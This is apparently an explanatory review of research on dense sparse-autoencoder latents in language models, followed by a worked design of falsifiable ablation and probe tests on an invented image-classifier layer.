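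For the meaningful-word class, Sun and colleagues checked how well a token's part of speech predicted whether the latent was active. Many latents in early layers had an AUC of about 0.8. This could mean that 80 percent of the tokens that activate the latent are meaningful words, while 80 percent of the tokens that don't activate it are words such as "the" and "of". They created the broad category of meaningful words after finding that ordinary parts of speech did not predict activity well enough, so a test on new text would make the finding more convincing.

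Latents with similar functions can have very different densities. In layer 25, 114 latents met the letter criterion, but only 21 of them were dense. One dense latent, active on 16 percent of tokens, affected tokens beginning with R, while a sparse latent, active on 0.6 percent, mainly affected tokens beginning with "br". This evidence comes from the weights, which show which tokens a latent would directly promote or suppress, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

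The principal-component class is defined by geometry and has no known meaning. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. Sun and colleagues found this only partly true. One pair of opposite latents reconstructed most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents lay mostly outside the first five components.

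The 21 dense letter latents made up 20 percent of the dense latents in layer 25, which implies a total of about 105 dense latents, or 0.6 percent of the SAE. Nullspace latents made up 40 percent. Because a latent can belong to both classes, together they cover at most 60 percent of the dense latents in that layer. Across the whole model, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

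### Latents that adjust the model's confidence

Nullspace latents are the clearest example of units that look meaningless but affect the output. A language model's unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The residual stream can have large values along directions that barely change these scores.

Values that the unembedding ignores can still affect predictions indirectly. Before the unembedding, RMSNorm divides the residual stream by its root mean square, so a large value in one direction shrinks the values in all the others. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, 3 and 4. The unembedding ignores the second, and the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens is twice the first number after normalisation. Increasing the second number would narrow this gap, because the first number would be smaller after normalisation.

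| | Divisor | First number after division | Probability of the likelier token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers present | 3.54 | 0.85 | 85% | 0.62 bits |
| Second number removed | 2.12 | 1.41 | 94% | 0.31 bits |
| Second number removed, divisor frozen | 3.54 | 0.85 | 85% | 0.62 bits |

The second number makes the model less confident without changing which token it prefers. If we freeze the divisor, removing the number has no effect.

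Sun and colleagues ran this test on layer 25 by removing the information along each selected latent's direction and measuring the change in the entropy of the model's predictions over 10,000 tokens. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and latent 14325 had an especially large effect. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the RMSNorm divisor. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, latent 13748, also correlated strongly with the model's entropy.

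This is strong evidence that the pair helps regulate the model's confidence, because the frozen-divisor test checks the proposed mechanism directly. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from a constant offset. The researchers replaced the value along each direction with its value in the SAE's decoder bias. For a dense latent, this can differ from the average value, because the latent itself adds to the average on many tokens. Mean ablation, which uses the average instead, would show how much of the effect depends on changes from token to token.

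Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may track other internal signals, so a nullspace latent doesn't necessarily regulate confidence.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some pairs of opposite features in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pairs track the current topic rather than represent the same topic in every text.

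They tested this by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it generates text:

1. Give the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases that activate each latent of the pair.
2. Let the model continue the passage, and ask another language model whether the continuation is more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. Remove the pair's subspace, add a vector towards one of the latents at twice its earlier activation in that passage, and generate a new continuation.
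4. Repeat the judgement and check whether any change from the first verdict is in the intended direction.

If steering had no effect, about half of these changes would go in the intended direction by chance. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5 percent did. The researchers then repeated the judgements using phrases that had activated the latents in other texts. For the 11 pairs in their main comparison, 2 to 5 percent of verdicts were unclear with phrases from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent with phrases from other texts.

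The outputs that changed as intended are good evidence that these directions can influence what the model writes about. The unclear verdicts are weaker evidence that the directions' meaning depends on the text. Even without steering, a continuation of a passage about a casino will resemble other phrases from that passage, and it may not resemble phrases about medicine or football at all. We might therefore see a similar gap for a direction with a fixed but abstract meaning. Repeating the comparison with random directions would show how much of the gap comes from shared subject matter.

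Steering at twice the earlier activation also shows what a direction can do at that strength, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general meaning that people find hard to describe, and they do not claim to have proved that the model binds topics to these directions.

### Persistence, correlation and effect

A signal that causes dense latents in every SAE may have no recognisable meaning, and even one that has a recognisable meaning may not affect the output. The table shows the results we would expect for four hypothetical signals, each present on every token and large enough for an SAE to learn.

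| Signal | Dense latents appear after retraining | Matches a simple description | Removing its variation changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that later layers ignore | Yes | No | No |
| Token position, which later layers ignore | Yes | Yes | No |
| A topic signal that later layers use, with a meaning that varies by text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Token position, which later layers use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

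Retraining gives the same result in every row, so we can't use it to tell whether a signal is useful. We also can't conclude that a signal is useless because we failed to find a description for it, since the topic signal is useful but has no fixed description.

The evidence that dense latents are useful is stronger for some of Sun and colleagues' classes than for others. The position and meaningful-word latents have interpretable correlates, but the researchers did not test whether removing them changes the output. The context-binding pairs have a causal effect but no fixed meaning. The confidence pair is the best-supported case of a useful dense signal because it has both an interpretable correlate and a causal effect.

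The dense subspaces also remain similar across groups of layers, including layers 10 to 22. This is weak evidence that the model uses them, because the residual stream is a running sum, and a signal that an early layer adds can remain there even if no later layer reads it.

### A low-rank dense component

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest that many dense latents come from a small part of the residual stream that is important to the model but unsuitable for sparse description. They placed a linear bottleneck beside the SAE. The bottleneck compresses each activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, with no limit on how often any of them is active. It can therefore rebuild signals that are always present, leaving the SAE to rebuild the rest.

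In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent. At the same sparsity, the SAE also did better in tests that used small groups of latents to predict labels or to change what a probe detected. These results support the idea that much of the dense activity comes from a few directions. But the bottleneck only moves the dense signals out of the SAE, so it doesn't explain what they mean.

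Deng and colleagues then removed various parts of the activations. Cross-entropy is the model's average loss when predicting the next token.

| What they removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The 24-dimensional component | Cross-entropy rose 7.5-fold |
| The first 24 principal components | Cross-entropy rose 2.8-fold |
| 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the component | Cross-entropy rose 2.9-fold |
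| The 24-dimensional component | Topic classification fell from 98.7% to chance |
| 2,048 sparse latents related to topic | Topic classification barely changed |

The model clearly depends on this component, but such a large increase in loss suggests a general breakdown, not just missing information. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a cross-entropy of about 12.5 nats. If the model's normal loss is above 1.7 nats, which is likely for ordinary web text, a 7.5-fold increase makes its predictions worse than uniform guessing.

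A breakdown like this could come from losing a constant offset. The component includes outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream with unusually large values. Zeroing the massive activations described earlier ruined some models, even though replacing them with their means did no harm. Replacing the component with its mean is therefore an essential control. If that caused little damage, most of the 7.5-fold increase would reflect a missing offset.

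An offset could also help explain why removing the first 24 principal components did less damage than removing the component, although Deng and colleagues describe the two as geometrically almost identical. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average activation first, whereas a bottleneck that helps rebuild the original activations may learn part of that average. The two removals would then take away different amounts of the average.

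The topic result is better evidence that the component carries information, because a constant cannot distinguish between topics. This evidence is stronger if the classifier was retrained after the removal, since it could then adjust to a missing offset, and a fall to chance would mean that the topic information was gone. A fixed classifier, or a language model answering directly, might fail only because its input had shifted.

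The comparisons with sparse latents are also uneven, because removing a subspace removes everything the activations contain along those directions, whereas removing 787 latents leaves whatever the other latents contribute there. Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse latents encode the component redundantly, which would explain why removing so many of them did relatively little damage.

### A real signal with the wrong units

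Even if a dense signal is real and useful, individual latents may describe it badly. Suppose the model uses a two-dimensional quantity that can point in any compass direction. An SAE can reconstruct it with four latents pointing north, east, south and west, each active for about half of all directions. Four latents pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west would work equally well. The model determines the plane but not which four latents represent it. This fits the finding that dense subspaces persist between training runs while individual latents change.

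Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this argument for features in general. A standard SAE gives each latent one decoder direction, and they prove that this forces the SAE to split features with two or more dimensions among several latents. Sun and colleagues accept part of the argument, noting that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the signals the model uses.

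The sparsity setting can also produce poor latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this on artificial data whose true features are known. Each feature is active 40 percent of the time, and on average two are active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for four features also included part of a fifth, correlated feature. Lowering L0 therefore does not reliably make latents more meaningful.

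Setting L0 too high causes a different problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs for GPT-2 small developed many dense latents when 512 could be active at once, and that these SAEs seemed noticeably less interpretable. GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 512 active latents can reconstruct activations well by learning the main directions of variance, much as principal component analysis does.

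A latent can also become active for reasons unrelated to content. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that a standard encoder responds to the length of the activation vector as well as its direction. For example, three latents with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 are all inactive at a threshold of 1. If the vector doubles in length and the encoder has no bias, the values become 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and all three latents become active although the direction has not changed. The added activity in this example reflects only responsiveness to length. This effect mainly explains why some tokens activate many latents, not why particular latents are active on so many tokens.

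Low interpretability scores fit the view that dense latents are poor units, but they don't prove it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structures and finds almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band. In its test, a judge tries to pick out the one example that does not belong among four that activated the latent. A latent that tracks a different topic in each text could easily fail this test and still be useful to the model.

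Researchers can also train an SAE to avoid dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, did this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025). They observed that the usual penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' firing rates, p_i, and not on how activity is spread among them. They added a term that grows with the square of each rate:

penalty = Σ p_i + (1/p₀) Σ p_i²

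Here p₀ sets the firing rate at which the second term becomes important. Suppose one SAE has ten latents that are each active on 10 percent of tokens, and another has one latent active on 55 percent and nine active on 5 percent. The firing rates sum to 1 in each SAE, so the usual penalty is the same for both. With p₀ = 0.1, the new penalty is 2 for the first SAE and 4.25 for the second.

In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most latents active on more than about 10 percent of tokens, with only slightly worse reconstruction. Interpretability scores weighted by how often each latent was active tended to improve. If dense latents were essential for reconstruction, we would expect it to worsen more. But the new SAEs could have kept the same information in a different form. For example, five latents that are each active on a different 8 percent of tokens can replace one that is active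 on 40 percent, and none of the five would count as dense.

Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, calling it "sweeping the problem under the rug". In an online discussion of their results, a reader asked whether frequent latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would move the SAE further from the model's real features. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible. Sun and colleagues argue against removing dense latents with such penalties and favour methods that can represent dense signals directly. Ablating the new latents as a group could test the splitting explanation. If their combined effect on the model's output matched that of the dense latent they replaced, the penalty would have changed the firing rates but not the signal.

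## What combination of tests would settle the question for one layer?

Tests can settle the question only if some possible results would count against each answer. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers who study the inside of neural networks rely too much on intuition and too rarely say what result would prove them wrong. They illustrate this by strengthening a vague claim about feature-selective neurons in steps. The table paraphrases each step and adds an equivalent claim about activation density.

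| Strength | Claim about selectivity | Equivalent claim about density |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of network function | High density reflects a rich representation |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, the network will contain selective neurons | If a layer is useful, many of its neurons will be active |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | If frequently active neurons are useful, ablating them will lower accuracy |
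| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature will lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating those will do more damage | Replacing informative neurons will lower accuracy more than replacing equally active but less informative ones. If activity is what matters, the damage will be equal |

No experiment could contradict the very weak claims, because "foundation" and "rich" have no agreed test. The weak claim about density is too easy to satisfy because half the neurons in an untrained ReLU layer are already active. The average claim involves an intervention, but zeroing a frequently active neuron can do damage simply by removing a constant offset. Only the strong claim includes a comparison that separates information from activity.

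*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) accepts this standard but doubts that current causal methods fully meet it. It argues that a falsifiable claim needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

### The layer and three hypotheses

Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs of animals into 20 equally common species with 80 percent accuracy. One of its dense layers has 512 ReLU neurons and an activation density of 70 percent, so about 358 neurons are active on an average image. This layer and the results below are invented for illustration.

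If the layer is the only route from the image to the output, the network must use something in it, because guessing would be right only 5 percent of the time. The open question is whether it uses the neurons responsible for the high density. Suppose 256 "frequent" neurons are each active on more than 90 percent of images, with an average of 95 percent, while the other 256 average 45 percent. The hypotheses concern the frequent neurons:

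- **Responsiveness:** their outputs carry no information about the species.
- **Unused information:** their outputs carry information about the species, but the network's answers do not depend on it.
- **Used information:** their outputs carry information about the species, and the network's answers depend on it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has neurons that compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. Only the neuron for i + j + k has a non-zero weight to the output, so the network never uses the other two values, although a probe can read them.

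### What each hypothesis predicts

The count-only probe takes as input the number of frequent neurons active on an image, and the full-pattern probe takes all 256 outputs. Resampled ablation replaces all 256 outputs with those from another image, chosen at random.

| Test | Responsiveness | Unused information | Used information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-only probe | Any accuracy | Any accuracy | Any accuracy |
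| Full-pattern probe | No better than the count | Better than the count | Better than the count |
| Full-pattern probe on an untrained network | At least as accurate as on the trained network | Could be more or less accurate | Usually less accurate |
| Resampled ablation | No loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
| Zero ablation | Possible loss | Possible loss | Likely loss |

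The count-only probe cannot separate the hypotheses by itself, but it provides the baseline for the full-pattern probe. Zero ablation cannot separate them either.

Resampling, which replaces the frequent neurons' outputs with their outputs for another image, is a better test of use. If these outputs are independent of both the species and the other neurons, the replacement values are as likely to occur with the current image as the original ones, so average accuracy stays the same however strongly the next layer responds to these neurons.

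For the untrained comparison, researchers can use a test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They run the same probe on B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model, with 100 random networks. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT better than chance, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.

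Researchers should also choose their pass marks before they see any results. As *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out, they then cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. Suitable marks for this layer might be:

- The frequent neurons discriminate if the full-pattern probe beats the count-only probe by at least 5 percentage points.
- The network uses them if resampling costs at least 2 points of overall accuracy, or at least 10 points for any species.
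- Resampling has no effect if the 95 percent interval for the overall loss lies entirely between −1 and 1 points and the interval for every species stays below 5.

A full-pattern probe that passes its threshold refutes the responsiveness hypothesis. A large enough loss from resampling refutes the unused-information hypothesis. Finding no effect from resampling counts against the used-information hypothesis, but refutes it only if the further checks described below also find nothing. Any other result leaves the question undecided.

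The probe might find nothing even though resampling hurts performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar case in vision transformers that count objects. Replacing the activations at some middle-layer positions changed the networks' answers, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the animal classifier, such a result would count against both the responsiveness and the unused-information hypotheses, because the network would be relying on something in the layer's outputs that varies between images.

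### Choosing comparable groups

Replacing all 256 neurons does not show which of their properties matters. Hayne and colleagues' grid of selectivity and mean activity comes close to a suitable design, but it does not match individual units for activity. Researchers could instead make two comparisons, with 40 neurons in each group:

- **Equal activity:** pair each neuron that carries a lot of information about the species with one that carries little. Within each pair, firing rates differ by at most 2 percentage points and mean outputs by at most 10 percent.
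- **Equal information:** pair each frequent neuron with a less active neuron that carries the same amount of information, to within 0.02 bits.

Information here means the mutual information between a neuron's graded output and the species. Researchers should use one set of images to choose the neurons, a second to train the probes, and a third to measure accuracy and damage.

Neurons with equal mean outputs can vary by different amounts, so resampling one group may change the next layer more than resampling the other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses a similar problem with SAE latents by adding random latents to the control group until both groups contribute about the same amount to the residual stream. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also uses controls matched for size. The latents it tested did more damage than the controls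 even in the quarter with the lowest activations, so high activation alone could not explain the difference.

However, matching the size of the change can hide a real effect. A network may use informative neurons by giving them larger outgoing weights, and matching would remove that advantage. Researchers should therefore report the comparison both with and without matching.

Tests that zero a chosen group of neurons should compare it with many random groups, because a single random group may be unusual. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) identified neurons in a code-writing language model that respond to particular Python constructs, such as a "for" loop, and compared them with 200 random groups of the same size. At the end of pretraining, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the average random group, with a 95 percent interval of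 0.10 to 0.70. The loss increases from zeroing random groups had a long-tailed distribution, so one random group could have given a misleading baseline.

### Damage by species and by training run

Researchers should report damage for each species as well as overall. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five channels that mattered most for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percent on average, while removing random channels made a negligible difference. They chose the channels by how much damage their removal did, so a study like this needs to measure the final drop in accuracy on new images. Otherwise, channels that looked important by chance will exaggerate the drop.

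Having more test images per class also makes the accuracy estimates more precise. If accuracy on a species is 80 percent, its 95 percent confidence interval is about ±11 points with 50 images, ±5.5 with 200 and ±3.5 with 500. The worst-affected of 20 species will usually show some loss by chance, so researchers could use half of the test images to identify that species and the other half to measure its loss.

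The tests should measure damage to the model's own answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the SAE features associated only with a probe shifted the probe's reading by 0.24 in relative terms, while removing the features associated with both the probe and the model's behaviour shifted it by 0.05. But removing the shared features had the larger effect on the model's outputs, changing 90 of 800 true-or-false answers. A large change in a probe's reading is therefore poor evidence that the model's answers have changed.

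The tests need to be run on more than one trained network, because results can vary widely between training runs. *Refit the Probe* removed information about parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) from a layer in four training runs of a small Mamba model. On average, the model lost 46 percent of its accuracy above chance, with a standard deviation of 40 points. In one run it lost no accuracy, although a new linear probe could no longer decode parity from that layer.

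For the animal classifier, researchers could train ten networks from different starting weights and repeat the whole procedure in each. If the ten losses have a standard deviation of s, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average loss is their mean ± 2.26s/√10. The calculation uses one loss per network because treating every image in every network as an independent result would make the interval much too narrow.

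### Three invented outcomes

The table gives average results for the 256 frequent neurons over ten training runs. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Invented result | Responsiveness | Used information | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation density of the layer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Count-only probe | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Full-pattern probe | 7% | 62% | 13% |
| Full-pattern probe, untrained network | 24% | 24% | 24% |
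| Overall accuracy lost, resampled | 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.5) | 27 points (23 to 31) | 1.6 points (1.3 to 1.9) |
| Largest loss for one species, resampled | 1 point | 41 points | 17 points |
| Overall accuracy lost, zeroed | 48 points (39 to 57) | 55 points (47 to 63) | 46 points (37 to 55) |

Density, the count-only probe and zero ablation barely distinguish the three outcomes. A researcher who used only these tests would probably conclude in each case that the frequent neurons are essential.

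If the layer is only responsive, the full-pattern probe does no better than the count, and resampling has no effect. Zeroing does so much damage because the later layers rely on the neurons' average outputs. Mean ablation could test this explanation.

In the used-information outcome, the probe easily exceeds its threshold and resampling lowers performance by 27 points. These results refute the other two hypotheses. If none of 20 untrained networks reaches 62 percent, the p-value for the untrained comparison is 0.048. This supports the idea that training made the species easier to read from these neurons, but the evidence that the network uses them comes from resampling.

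The matched groups help explain the difference between these two outcomes. The next table shows the overall accuracy lost when researchers resample 40 neurons.

| Invented comparison | Responsiveness | Used information |
|---|---|---|
| Equal activity: more informative group | 5.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Equal activity: less informative group | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Equal information: more active group | 0.1 points | 3.0 points |
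| Equal information: less active group | 0.1 points | 3.1 points |

In both outcomes, damage depends on how informative the neurons are, even among equally active ones, and activity makes almost no difference among equally informative neurons. The outcomes differ in where the information is. In the responsiveness outcome, researchers could find informative neurons only in the less active half of the layer, so all the equal-activity pairs came from there. In the used-information outcome, many frequently active neurons were informative too. If the more active group had done clearly more damage at equal information, that would be evidence that activity matters for some other reason.

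In the mixed outcome, the overall loss is 1.6 points, which is too small to reach the threshold for use but too large to count as no effect. Nearly all of this loss comes from leopards, which lose 17 points, and jaguars, which lose 15. Together they lower the average over 20 species by 1.6 points. The probe's 13 percent is also an average over very different cases. A probe trained only to tell leopards from jaguars is right 86 percent of the time in the trained network and 55 percent in the untrained one.

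Resampling smaller groups then shows that almost all the damage comes from resampling 30 of the frequent neurons, while resampling the other 226 has no measurable effect. Most of the frequent neurons in this layer are therefore only responsive, but a few carry information that the network needs for two species. A single figure for the layer, such as density, probe accuracy or overall damage, would not show both facts.

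A useful measure from *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* compares the damage to a target class with the damage to other classes. For the 30 neurons, the damage would be large for leopards and jaguars and close to zero for other species.

### What a null result leaves undecided

Suppose the full-pattern probe reaches 62 percent but resampling lowers performance by only 0.2 points. The unused-information hypothesis predicts this result, but it could also occur because the rest of the layer carries the same information.

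A null result is informative only if the ablation made the information unavailable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) draws no causal conclusion from one of its ablations because probes could still read the information afterwards. *Refit the Probe* recommends training a new probe after every ablation. When it removed only the original probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. The paper then removed more directions until the information was hard or impossible to read. On two tasks where the models had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy after the removal of one direction, removing the additional directions reduced their accuracy above chance by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of ten cases. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent.

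For the animal classifier, researchers would resample the frequent neurons and train a new probe on the whole layer. If the probe could still identify the species, they would test for redundancy by resampling other neurons that predict the frequent neurons' outputs, first alone and then together with the frequent neurons. A large drop in accuracy only when both groups were resampled would confirm redundancy.

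Some replacement values can also reveal redundancy that others miss. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, neurons A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Zeroing A never changes the output, because B still equals X. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Resampling A would sometimes make this change, but it would miss the redundancy if the next layer took a majority vote of three copies, because changing one copy could not alter the result.

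Retraining the damaged network cannot replace these tests, because the remaining neurons can learn to compensate. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a network that had lost about 80 percent of the filters in its most important layers recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after further training.

A null result from the probe may instead mean that it was trained on the wrong labels. The frequent neurons might carry information about background, lighting or pose, but not species. Researchers can train probes for these properties, but they may not think of the right one. Resampling doesn't require them to guess the property, because they can measure how much it changes the network's probabilities for all 20 species. If the probabilities change but the top answer does not, the neurons may affect the network's confidence.

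**Too little data** produces wide intervals. A loss of 0.2 points with an interval of −4 to 4.4 is compatible with no effect or a substantial one. Suppose resampling changes whether the answer is right on 10 percent of images, about equally often in each direction. Researchers would then need about 3,800 images to estimate a single network's overall loss to within 1 point. With 500 images of a species, the interval for that species would be about ±2.8 points. More images narrow these intervals, but researchers would have to train more networks to measure how much the result varies between them.

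More data will not help if the test cannot detect a difference. In one comparison in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, both conditions scored exactly zero in all eight matched cases, which left a conventional equivalence test undefined. A classifier that gets every image right by a wide margin poses a similar problem. Researchers could use harder images, or measure the gap between the network's score for the correct species and its highest score for any other species.

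The set of images may also be too narrow. If every photograph shows an animal in daylight, a neuron that helps the network recognise animals at night may look constant and useless. Wilam tested how much the mix of inputs matters by reweighting properties of the code around each Python construct. For the typical construct, this changed the reading of the neurons more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the original mix. For the animal classifier, researchers should record the mix of lighting, backgrounds and poses, then repeat the tests on images that deliberately vary them. They should also remeasure firing rates, because neurons active on 95 percent of daylight photographs may be active on a far smaller share of night photographs.
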